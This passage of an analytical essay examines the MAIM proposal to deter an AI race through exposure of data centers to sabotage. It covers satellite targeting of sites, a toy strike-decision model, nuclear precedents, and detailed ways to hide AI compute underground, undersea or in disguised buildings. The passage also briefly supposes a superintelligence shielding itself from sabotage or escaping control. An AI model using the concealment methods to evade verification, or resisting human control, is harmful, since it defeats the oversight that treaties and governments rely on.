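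Photographs are weaker evidence of whether an attack on a data center succeeded. They can show a burned roof, but fire sprinklers can ruin servers in a hall that looks intact from above. According to Mitk.am, the researcher Oleg Shakirov said after the Yandex strikes that nobody really knew how bad the damage was, but he assumed it was considerable because two of the data centers were still offline. In the Gulf, AWS announced that some data was beyond recovery, which was a better damage assessment than any satellite could provide.

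Fake pictures make the problem worse for anyone who relies on public sources. DW reports that AI now makes it trivial to add convincing destruction to a real satellite image, and that such fakes have spread widely during the war with Iran. A state with its own satellite can check whether a picture is real, but an armed group that found a picture of a ruined data center on social media might believe it had won.

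### Who gains from commercial images

Great powers gain the least because they already have good satellites, but Iran had much more to gain. In their 2024 *Washington Post* report, *Iran seeks China’s help with surveillance satellites, officials say*, Warrick and Mekhennet put the resolution of Iran's Khayyam satellite at about one meter and that of Chang Guang's best at 30 centimeters. At those resolutions, the Chinese pictures would have about eleven pixels for every one of Khayyam's. At one meter, an analyst can recognize a large building but can't reliably identify the type of an aircraft parked beside it.

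Armed groups without satellites can gain even more. The *Washington Post* saw a confidential assessment that Iran had already passed Chinese commercial satellite images to groups such as the Houthis and militias in Syria and Iraq. Kasapoglu's *War Above War* also lists the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary force, as a customer of China's satellite industry. The Space Review says that Iran used commercial images to direct its missiles and drones, but that how much Russia supplied to Iran is unknown.

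Most of these buyers can't reach the largest campuses. The Houthis, for example, have no weapon that could hit Texas. Vogt and Kollars point out for the Modern War Institute that most data centers in the United States and China are inside those countries' borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. China has missiles that could reach an American campus, but it also has its own satellites to find one. Saboteurs already inside the United States would need little more than a street address, and hackers wouldn't need an address at all.

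Commercial images could help attackers most against data centers in the Gulf, which are within range of Iranian drones and of armed groups that buy or borrow such images. Even there, the most useful image would probably show something that moves, such as the air defenses that the United Arab Emirates is considering placing around its new sites.

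## The case that exposure to attack deters a race

Iranian missiles and drones led Emirati officials to consider splitting up their giant campus. Proponents of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, would rather keep such sites exposed, because they think fear of attack would discourage a race.

The idea of threatening to attack AI data centers is older than MAIM, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI. *Refining MAIM*, an essay by David Abecassis for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), opens with a 2023 op-ed in *Time* by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. He called for an international moratorium on frontier AI, whose members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter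 by airstrike". MAIM applies a similar threat between rivals that have no such agreement.

### Why a government might hold back

Hendrycks and colleagues define superintelligence as AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A state that had it alone could invent new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them, and might find a way around nuclear deterrence. Promises of good behavior would do little to reassure those rivals. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

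They think the most likely route to such dominance is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build better AI systems. A lead of a few months could then become an enormous gap in ability. The process might also produce a system that nobody could control, so even the builder's allies would have a reason to object.

A recursion would need a great many chips. According to Hendrycks and Khoja, the data centers involved cost billions of dollars and are too large and hot to bury easily. They add that most AI companies protect their secrets poorly and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. A builder could fix these weaknesses, but fixing them would take time and money it would rather spend on AI.

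A government making a bid for dominance would have to build a campus that its rivals could photograph from the first day of earthworks. The rivals would have a year or more to prepare, and strong reason to act before the project succeeded. If the government expects to lose the campus and start a crisis, it does better to hold back, and the same is true of any rival considering its own bid.

MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence, in which each side threatens to retaliate after an attack, because a rival would act before the builder could use its new power. The rival doesn't need weapons that can survive a first strike, and the builder can fear losing its project even if it can't tell who sabotaged it. The proposed escalation ladder starts with spying and covert sabotage, continues through open cyberattacks to strikes on data centers, and ends in wider hostilities. The early steps give the builder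 a chance to stop.

### Keeping the threat stable

*Superintelligence Strategy*, which proposes MAIM, claims that rivals could already sabotage each other's projects, and that governments should make this situation safer. It recommends that governments explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would respond. Companies would build data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Inspectors, eventually with the help of AI, would distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that only serves consumers. Governments would also avoid hardening their sites in ways that a rival might see as a serious escalation.

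Moving data centers away from cities might save lives, but it wouldn't spare everyone who depends on them, as the strikes on Yandex showed. Separating dangerous projects from ordinary services is also hard when one campus can host both.

The advice on security is harder to accept. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, suggests that a supporter of MAIM might favor not pursuing the highest level of cybersecurity, because weaker defenses would let rivals see more and make cyberattacks more effective. A rival government would then be less likely to consider missiles because its hackers had failed. But it would be hard to leave a laboratory open to Chinese intelligence without also leaving it open to criminals, and *Superintelligence Strategy* warns about dangerous AI falling into the hands of terrorists.

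### What observers might miss

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks that MAIM depends on governments observing each other much better than they can. He argues this in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits.

Arnold worries about two opposite mistakes. American analysts might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was racing for superintelligence, when it was preparing a national cloud service. The United States might then sabotage a harmless project, and China might retaliate. Or the analysts might overlook a powerful new model design and do nothing until China had won.

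He first questions whether chips, computing power and data centers are good measures of progress. Algorithms, model designs and more efficient ways of learning from data may matter just as much. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, whose developers said that better algorithms had helped them build it cheaply. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised. Large sites still matter, because a company with a better algorithm can get further by running it on a bigger campus. But DeepSeek's success weakens the connection between a site's size, which outsiders can measure, and the danger it poses.

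Arnold also thinks that progress could be too fast for observers. In the "fast takeoff" described by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, AI becomes superintelligent within minutes, hours or days. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals plenty of time. Even a very fast takeoff would need chips that were already installed, so satellites could give a warning long beforehand. The warning would be vague, though, because every large campus would look equally suspicious.

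His third objection is that there are many places to watch. At least a dozen American laboratories develop frontier models, some at several sites, and allied countries have more. Arnold thinks China has the easier task, because American companies are careless about security and an open society is easier to spy on. American analysts can learn something from the models that Chinese companies release, but infiltrating the companies is probably much harder. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that AI-assisted inspections could help if development eventually needs fewer computers or less centralization. Arnold objects that nobody has built these tools, and that superintelligence might be close before anyone does. His third objection is stronger for research teams than for data centers, because only a handful of campuses have reached a gigawatt.

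Spying can also cause a crisis. An agent inside a laboratory who can report on its progress can steal its methods too, so the victim may take monitoring for an attempt to get ahead. Arnold expects both sides to respond with secrecy and disinformation. Satellite photographs avoid much of this danger because they can't be used to copy a model, but they don't show what the computers are doing. Governments would need the more provocative kind of spying to find that out, and it is the information that matters most to MAIM.

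Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor observation and sudden breakthroughs make conflict more likely, but reply that any race to superintelligence would have these problems, with or without MAIM. That is fair, since governments would worry about each other's projects anyway. But it doesn't settle whether they should leave their sites exposed. A rival that wrongly suspected a campus could easily attack it if the site were exposed, but might decide that attacking was pointless if the site were well protected.

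### The preemptive spiral

In Arnold's most alarming scenario, each government fears that the other is about to attack. One government's leaders reason that if the other side believes they are close to superintelligence, it will strike their data centers and they will lose, so they strike first. The other government can reason the same way, which gives it another motive to hurry.

This resembles the danger of two air forces keeping all their bombers on open airfields, except that bombing an airfield destroys planes that could have bombed yours, while bombing a data center leaves the other side's missiles and hackers in place. A reader commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* made a similar point, asking why sabotaging a rival's AI project would stop the rival from sabotaging yours.

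The spiral would be more plausible if the AI in the data center also ran the attacks, or if an early strike set the rival back so far that it no longer felt able to demand concessions. Otherwise, a government that expects an attack would gain more by dispersing its computers and backing up its models than by attacking first.

A simpler reason to hurry is that superintelligence might eventually protect itself against sabotage. A rival would have to act before then, and might miss its chance by waiting for better information. Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, warns in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that a state could feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believed that a rival was close to neutralizing its deterrent.

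### Red lines that satellites can't see

Deterrence normally requires a red line, an action that will bring a response. Hendrycks's example is thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. He has said that this process of AI improving AI would probably take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it.

MIRI's essay gives several reasons to doubt this. AI already helps human researchers, and its share of the work can grow gradually, so a builder can approach the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Arms control specialists call this salami slicing. A model that is good at ordinary programming will also tend to be good at AI research, so a harmless commercial project may bring a company close to the line. Developers themselves have trouble predicting their next model's abilities, and they can add more after training, yet a foreign government would have to judge all this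 from a distance.

Abecassis also argues that the plan for inspections is circular. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would let governments demand more transparency from each other. But if a government can't tell without inspections whether a rival has crossed the line, its threat to punish a crossing is weak, and the rival has little reason to admit inspectors. The government could threaten something else, such as an attack on ordinary data centers, but that would be blackmail against a country that might have done nothing wrong.

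Wildeford and Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, contrast AI development with nuclear war. A government under nuclear attack can see missiles coming and usually knows who launched them, but it may have no comparable moment when it learns that a rival has gone too far with AI. Even if a country developed AI in the open, they write, its rival might be unable to judge how dangerous the resulting system was.

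Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons after a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure. Nobody knows how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival seems willing to test the threshold. Governments could also clarify their limits through regular talks, or through small acts of sabotage if talks failed.

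The comparison with a cyberattack is limited because rivals could disagree about whether an intelligence recursion had happened at all. If hackers shut down the American power grid, everyone would know it, even if nobody knew how the United States would respond. Vagueness about the punishment may make a government cautious, but the government needs some way to know what its rival will treat as an offense.

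Abecassis proposes drawing the line much earlier, for example at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of too many of them in data centers. Satellites would be far more useful for enforcing a limit on data centers, but governments would have to stop companies from building campuses for ordinary customers as well as for dangerous research, which would delay some of AI's benefits.

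### Whether the threat is believable

The threat of an attack is also a weaker deterrent if the attack would accomplish little. MIRI's essay argues that sabotage would mostly cause delays, because developers monitor their training runs closely and can restart from an earlier version. Chips may also be spread over several sites and belong to different organizations, which makes it harder to disable enough of them. In the war games Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players often sabotaged each other's AI projects, but neither side stopped. He admits that this is a small sample. The players were also acting under assumptions built into the games.

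The builder can threaten retaliation too. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese leader might prefer the risk of future American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could try to strengthen that preference by promising massive retaliation and protecting its data centers.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that criticisms like these wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of nuclear deterrence, since the scheme doesn't rely on retaliation. They are right that an attacker doesn't need a second strike to stop an AI project. But the attacker still has to fear the builder's response, and a missile attack on American soil would be very hard to disguise.

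Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) raised a further problem in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary. As quoted in the reply by Hendrycks and Khoja, they argued that a country has little reason not to take the chance of continuing its AI project, since it loses the project whether it halts the work or a rival destroys it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if a determined rival keeps going, though the benefits they describe are more modest than preventing the race. The threat might push the rival toward less dangerous methods, and protecting itself would use up its resources.

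In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr still considers intelligence about a rival's progress too unreliable to justify a war. He prefers a combination of mutual restraint, assurance and resilience.

### A simple model of the choice to strike

The following model is illustrative, and its numbers are invented. Suppose that a rival is watching a new campus and has to decide whether to attack it. It considers four quantities:

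- *p*, its belief that the site is a bid for dominance, as a probability
- *s*, the chance that a strike would stop the bid
- *L*, the loss it would suffer if the bid succeeded
- *C*, the cost of striking, including the expected retaliation

The rival strikes if *p* × *s* × *L* exceeds *C*. Let the loss be 100 and the cost of striking 20.

| Belief (*p*) | Chance of success (*s*) | *p* × *s* × *L* | Choice |
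|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 15 | Wait |
| 0.3 | 0.8 | 24 | Strike |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 8 | Wait |

The rival is equally suspicious in the first two cases, but its decision changes in the second because an attack is more likely to succeed. When *s* is 0.5, the rival must be more than 40% sure that the site is a bid for dominance before it attacks. Raising *s* to 0.8 lowers that threshold to 25%. Target data can therefore make an attack more likely even if it reveals nothing new about the builder's intentions. Reassurance has the opposite effect, as the last row shows.

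Public photographs would probably change *s* only slightly for a great power, which has its own satellites. Leaving a site unprotected could change *s* much more. Photographs do little to change *p* once a campus is finished, because they can't show what the campus is for.

The model so far leaves out the builder's decision, and a builder that fears an attack might not make a bid. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes how advocates of racing see the choice. If both countries hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Each country then does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, and they reject this picture of the race.

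Now suppose there is a chance *x* that the other country notices a lone bid, attacks it and reduces the builder's payoff to 0. Racing is then worth 4 × (1 − *x*) on average, while holding back is still worth 3, so the builder is better off holding back if *x* is greater than 0.25. With these payoffs, the other country wouldn't need a very reliable attack to deter the builder.

The result depends on both countries holding back. If the builder expects its rival to race in secret, restraint has a payoff of 0, and even a risky bid looks better. The RAND argument about losing the project either way is persuasive in this case, but much less so when the rival has stopped too, because the builder can then give up its project and still keep its place in the balance of power. To hold back, each side would need good evidence of the other's restraint, or confidence that it could stop a secret project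 in time.

Successful deterrence should also make the rival less suspicious. If it knows that few governments would dare to make a bid, it might lower *p* from 0.3 to 0.2. The product would then be 16, and the rival would leave the campus alone even though a strike had an 80% chance of success. Exposure can prevent both the race and the attack, as MAIM's supporters hope, but it can also lead to an attack on a harmless site if the rival stays as suspicious as before.

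The model omits a great deal. It treats an attack as either a success or a failure, although the most likely result may be a delay of some months. The rival gets only one decision, so it can't wait for better evidence or find that it has waited too long. The rival's loss from striking is a fixed number, although the builder can raise it with threats, and a nuclear war would make every other number in the table meaningless. The model also includes only two countries, although one might build its campus in a third.

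Even the size of *L* is in dispute. James Fearon, a contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, doubts that human-level AI would enable a country to disarm a well-prepared nuclear power or block all its missiles. If he is right, *L* is much smaller than MAIM assumes, at least between the United States and China. Karl Mueller, another contributor, points out that governments act on what they believe, so a leader who wrongly thinks a rival is about to gain a perfect first strike may attack anyway. Sarah Kreps worries most about a long period in which nobody knows how far the others have got, and she thinks a faster and more transparent race might be safer.

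Delaney uses a different method to reach a probability of about 25% for MAIM, multiplying three estimates. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone built superintelligence. If China believed that, he gives a 60% chance that it would delay the American project by at least six months through sabotage or attack. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show how quickly the argument weakens when it depends on several uncertain steps.

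### Protecting sites instead

RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose nearly the opposite of deliberate vulnerability. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, they aim to deter conflict by making the American AI industry more resilient. Mueller's paper in the collection by Kreps and colleagues similarly lists hardening and concealment among the ways to discourage an attack, along with threats of retaliation and offers to share technology.

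In the model, these protections lower *s*. With *p* at 0.3, reducing *s* from 0.8 to 0.5 is enough to make the rival wait. But they also reduce *x*, so a government that did want to race would have less to fear. Hendrycks and Khoja expect a secretive race between hardened sites to cause panic and uncontrolled escalation.

Whether it is better to leave sites exposed or make them resilient depends largely on how often rivals would mistake an ordinary campus for a bid for dominance. If rivals could reliably tell the difference, exposed sites might restrain a reckless government without endangering a careful one. But outsiders usually can't tell what a campus is for, so resilience currently looks safer. The Emirati officials who considered scattering their sites seem to have reached a similar conclusion.

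### China's bomb, 1964

Nobody has tried to deter a bid for superintelligence, but governments have watched rivals build nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues mention in passing that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, by the historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, reconstructs the debate from declassified documents.

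American satellites and U-2 planes, some flown by Taiwanese pilots, photographed China's nuclear plants and its test site at Lop Nur. President Kennedy was worried enough about China's nuclear program to have his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, ask Khrushchev in July 1963 about ways to limit it, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

The following spring Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, argued against an attack. He thought a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks. He added that the United States might not know where all the plants were, and that bombing the known ones would delay the program by a few years at best. On September 15, 1964, the president's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked American strike. China tested its first bomb on October 16.

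In the model's terms, Johnson argued that *L* was smaller than people feared, *s* was doubtful and *C* was high. The officials had little doubt that China wanted a bomb, so *p* was close to 1, yet they still held back from attacking. This is encouraging for anyone who fears that a visible program will automatically provoke an attack.

China's case is less encouraging for MAIM, because exposure to attack didn't deter its leaders. They knew they had powerful enemies and carried on with their nuclear program. In 1964 they also began moving important industries into the interior, where they later built additional nuclear plants.

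The photographs were misleading about timing too. In late August, American intelligence estimated that the test site could be ready in about two months, but thought a test was unlikely before the end of the year because China seemed to lack the necessary material. Analysts expected a plutonium bomb, but China used enriched uranium from a plant whose progress they had underestimated. They had photographed the plant but didn't know how much uranium it had produced.

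### Osirak, 1981

Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq. France was openly building the Osirak research reactor near Baghdad, and international inspectors had access to it. Iranian jets had slightly damaged the site in September 1980, soon after Iraq invaded Iran. On June 7, 1981, eight Israeli F-16s bombed the reactor before it began operating.

Israel's leaders believed that an Iraqi bomb would threaten their country's survival, so *L* was very large to them. The program seemed to depend on one building, which made a successful strike look likely. Iraq had no nuclear weapons, shared no border with Israel and was fighting Iran, so its ability to retaliate was limited. Israel also had a deadline, because bombing the reactor once it was running might have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

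A data center has no radioactive core, but a government that believed the first training run could produce a decisive breakthrough might still strike before the center opened. The government could use satellite photographs of the roof and cooling equipment to estimate how much time remained.

Osirak also shows how a successful strike can make future observation harder. The raid destroyed the reactor, and Iraq then turned to enriching uranium in secret, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack prompted a covert weapons program where none had existed, although it also forced Iraq onto a slower technical path. Scholars still dispute whether Iraq would have used Osirak to get a bomb.

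Exposure did not deter Iraq beforehand. It kept building after the Iranian raid, even though everyone knew where the reactor was.

### When countries attack nuclear programs

China and Iraq are only two cases, and other cases could support a different view. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a country attacked another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered doing so, and used statistics to find what made this more likely.

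Fuhrmann and Kreps found that attacks, or serious plans for them, were more likely when the two countries had fought before, when their foreign policy interests diverged, and when a highly autocratic government was seeking the weapons. They concluded that countries would accept substantial harm to their own interests if they believed a particular rival's bomb would seriously threaten them.

None of these three conditions concerns how easy the facilities were to see. Visibility could still matter, because a government has to find a building before it can bomb it. But the results suggest that the relationship between two countries strongly affects what they do with the information. For example, the United States can photograph British data centers as easily as Chinese ones, but it doesn't worry about what Britain might do with them.

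The study has limits as evidence about AI. Attacks on nuclear programs are rare, and several took place during wars that had started for other reasons. Counting serious plans as well as actual attacks adds cases, but a government that discusses an attack may not intend to carry it out. The study also concerns countries that did not yet have nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja's comparison of MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear program has the same limit, since Iran has no bomb. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, so either would risk much worse retaliation by bombing the other's data centers than Israel did by bombing Osirak.

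## Whether a large AI data center can be hidden

The vulnerability of its known data centers can restrain a government only if it has no secret ones. The possibility of secret sites also limits reassurance, because a rival that has counted every known site may still worry that it has missed some. How justified that worry is depends on what the rival's analysts are trying to do.

The easiest task is to watch a data center whose location is already known, as Epoch AI does with Abilene. Finding an unknown site is harder, even if its owner has done nothing to hide it, and finding one whose builder is actively concealing it is hardest. Active concealment here means something like a government putting its computers inside a fake factory, not a company simply issuing no press release.

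Most of the public successes have involved sites whose locations were already known or suspected. Krawec knew where the Khazna and Colossus 1 sites were before she looked at any pictures of them. Epoch AI does search for new sites, but it usually starts from a news report or a rumor. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some data centers are too obscure to find even this way, and that the many sites under 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of computing capacity.

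### How small a site can be and still be found

In *How to Catch a GPU*, written for the Existential Risk Observatory, Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten try to estimate how small a data center must be to escape detection. They rely mainly on cooling equipment, which looks more ordinary as a site shrinks.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling equipment outside | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
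| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant | Much larger buildings |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Small air-conditioning units | 43% of American commercial buildings |

The largest of these sites would fit into a building of about 2,000 square meters, less than a third of a soccer field. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside such a small building would look odd. Cooling towers are not economical below 5 to 10 megawatts, so smaller sites would lack this clue. The smallest site in the table would fit into a 12-meter shipping container.

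Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody hides them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They think nobody can rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult.

The 10-megawatt threshold depends on one study of an image classifier, which Joshua Clymer published in 2025. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Clymer's software recognized every data center in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. Those four were 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts, so the sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10. The software's real limit could be well below 10 megawatts, and intelligence agencies may have better methods. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that one study can't establish the smallest detectable size.

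Krawec is much more pessimistic. In the Federation of American Scientists study, she doubts that analysts could find even hyperscale data centers, which she defines as at least 50 to 100 megawatts, without already knowing their locations. The buildings may look too generic. Software that searched for them automatically would need many training images and would have to distinguish data centers from other industrial sites. She considers such automated searches "primarily conceptual at present".

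Part of the disagreement may be about false alarms. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings big enough to house a secret data center, and one of them does. A program that recognizes 90% of data centers and wrongly flags only 1% of other buildings would probably flag the right one, along with about 100 warehouses and factories. Clymer's perfect score above 10 megawatts covers only actual data centers, so it doesn't measure false alarms. The score is decent evidence that an analyst could identify a site of that size after being told where to look, but weak evidence that anyone could find it by searching a whole country. A government with its own satellites and hundreds of analysts could still check 100 false alarms, but a small research group probably couldn't.

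A site at this threshold would also be tiny by the leading companies' standards. Colossus 2 has about 110 times as much computing capacity. Ten thousand H100s would need about ten months to train Grok 4 if they ran at their theoretical peak, and perhaps two years in practice. A secret site of that size would do little to help a government win an AI race, but it could violate a treaty that set a low limit for everyone.

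The amount of hardware needed to reach a given level of ability is also falling. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites estimates that each year better algorithms reduce the computation required by a factor of about three, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued, a training run that needs a 100-megawatt site today would need only about 4 megawatts in two years. The largest campuses would benefit from the same improvements, so a small secret site would probably stay behind them. But it could eventually produce a model as capable as today's best, which might worry a government that considers those models dangerous.

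### What the chip count rules out

Counting chips can limit the possible size of a hidden data center without requiring anyone to recognize the building. A secret data center can't contain more chips than the world has produced, minus those whose locations are known. Epoch AI has yet to trace 4.5 million of the leading AI chips to a particular company. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for, which they treat as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

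The bound is very loose. At about one kilowatt per chip, a million chips would draw 1,000 megawatts, nearly as much as Amazon's New Carlisle campus. To rule out a secret 100-megawatt site, investigators would have to account for 99.5% of all chips, leaving only 100,000 untraced. But a single builder is unlikely to control every untraced chip, since many probably belong to small companies that nobody has investigated.

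It isn't a strict upper bound either, because knowing who owns a chip doesn't reveal where it is. A company whose purchases are public could install some of its chips in an unannounced building, perhaps at its government's request. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, Epoch AI had identified sites housing only 15% of the world's leading AI chips. Its database has grown since then but still covers less than half of the world's AI computing capacity, so the public knows who owns many chips but not which buildings they are in.

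Scher and Thiergart nevertheless recommend tracking chips rather than relying on a search for secret data centers. Fewer than 20 factories are needed to make AI chips, so inspectors could follow new chips from the factory to the data center. Inspectors would also avoid examining thousands of irrelevant buildings, because AI accounted for less than a fifth of data centers' power consumption in the 2024 estimate that Scher and Thiergart cite. Tracking would work much better for future chips than for the millions already sold, and it would require cooperation from the countries that make the chips.

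Even a complete list of data centers would leave places to hide chips. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes how an operator could keep undeclared chips in an ordinary server room, build a secret room at a declared site, or move chips out of inspectors' way during a visit. Baker and colleagues suggest security cameras and checks for hidden rooms. A declared data center with too many chips might look normal in satellite images.

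### Underground and under the sea

A government that wanted to hide a large site could put it underground. The Soviet Union built three plutonium reactors and a reprocessing plant inside a mountain beside the Yenisei River, at a closed city then called Krasnoyarsk-26. Pabian (2015) writes in *Commercial Satellite Imagery as an Evolving Open-Source Verification Technology* that American intelligence had nevertheless identified all the Soviet centers for producing nuclear explosive material by 1965, but that the program's secrecy left significant gaps in what the West knew about it.

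The builder of an underground data center would have to get rid of a lot of rock. If a 100-megawatt site had ten times the floor space of the 10-megawatt site described above, and ceilings five meters high, its halls would have a volume of 100,000 cubic meters. Removing that much rock would take at least 10,000 truckloads of ten cubic meters each. Using an existing mine would avoid much of the digging, and a working mine would provide an excuse for the trucks.

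Heat would be a problem for as long as the site operated. To carry away 100 megawatts, cooling water that warmed by 10°C would have to flow at about 2.4 cubic meters a second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool every 17 minutes. The site would need a source of water and somewhere to release the heat, probably a river or cooling towers on the surface. Vibration sensors might also pick up the pumps and fans, but *How to Catch a GPU* notes that the sensors would have to be close to the site and that the builder could dampen the vibrations. They could help confirm a suspicion about a particular site, but they wouldn't be a practical way to search a whole country.

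Putting a data center under the sea solves the cooling problem but creates several others. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether a state could secretly run 100,000 H100-equivalents on the seabed. It estimates that this would take 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 sealed pods of 2 megawatts each, spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. Microsoft ran a much smaller pod of 864 servers off Orkney, in Scotland, from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of the servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land, but Microsoft later abandoned the project.

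Maintenance looks like the biggest obstacle to hiding a large AI data center on the seabed. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected failures interrupted training 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have an interruption about every half hour. Technicians often fix network faults by unplugging a component, cleaning it and plugging it back in, which they can't do inside a sealed pod underwater. A government could instead install many spare parts and connections, at considerable cost.

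If it managed that, a thermal satellite would probably not notice the site. Teague and colleagues calculate how fast the water would have to move to carry the heat away unnoticed:

Current speed = heat released ÷ (heat capacity of the water × temperature rise × width of the site × depth of water warmed)

The paper's calculation for the hardest case to hide uses 200 megawatts of heat, a site 100 meters wide and a warmed layer 10 meters deep. Seawater takes about 4 million joules per cubic meter to warm by one degree, so a current of only 0.17 meters a second would keep the rise below 0.3°C, small enough for natural variation to mask. According to the paper, coastal currents are usually well above that speed. In still water, however, 150 megawatts could warm the surface by 0.7 to 2.4°C.

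Listening for the site would be a little more promising. Its transformers would hum at 100 or 120 hertz, and a sensor might detect the hum from 5 to 20 kilometers away. But ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies. The sensor would also usually have to be inside the other country's territorial waters, which extend about 22 kilometers from the coast.

The builder of an underwater data center would run the greatest risk of detection during construction. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can handle the large power cables the site would need. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can help find a ship that has switched its transponder off. The shipyards that could make the pods are also few and well known. Teague and colleagues conclude that an underwater site is possible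 but that a government would find it easier to hide a data center underground or in an ordinary industrial building. They studied those alternatives in much less detail, so this ranking is more an informed judgment than a result.

### Ordinary buildings and private power plants

Disguising a data center as an ordinary industrial building requires no tunnels or cable ships. The equipment can arrive in normal deliveries, and nobody will be surprised to see workers coming and going. The disguise is harder to maintain in a country where many people can look at the site and talk about it, but Teague and colleagues think this method has the lowest barriers of those they compare.

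A convincing disguise has to fit the site's electricity use. A 10-megawatt data center could pass for a large cold store or a small factory. Few industries use 1,000 megawatts at one site, and those that do tend to have conspicuous features. An aluminum smelter, for example, needs regular shipments of raw material and ships out metal. Pabian explains how analysts use such features to tell a coal-fired power station from a nuclear one. Both have generator halls and cooling systems, but only the coal station has piles of coal and long conveyors leading to the boilers. Similarly, a careful analyst would probably notice if a disguised data center had a smelter's buildings but not its freight.

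An AI data center may be easiest to disguise as another kind of data center. That would account for the cooling equipment, generators and power lines, so the owner would only have to lie about the chips. A large cryptocurrency mine could also serve as a cover.

A builder could generate power on site to keep the data center's electricity use out of the utility's records. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this relatively straightforward at any scale, and point out that it could become less suspicious as more American data centers supply their own power. It would work against an observer who has only those records, but one with satellite images could look for the power plant. A 100-megawatt site would need at least six gas turbines like those in Southaven, plus a pipeline or fuel deliveries. In Memphis, neighbors counted such turbines with a thermal camera.

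Nuclear reactors wouldn't need a gas pipeline. Scher and Thiergart mention that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each producing tens to low hundreds of megawatts of electricity. They think a state could secretly assemble hundreds of megawatts for a training run, though not easily. A secret reactor would presumably attract even more attention than a secret data center if anyone found it.

The builder could also take power from the grid through buried cables. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* considers it unlikely that any large data center currently gets its power this way, but most existing sites have no reason to hide. A government already planning to dig out a mountain for its data center might also accept the cost of burying the cables.

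### Many small sites

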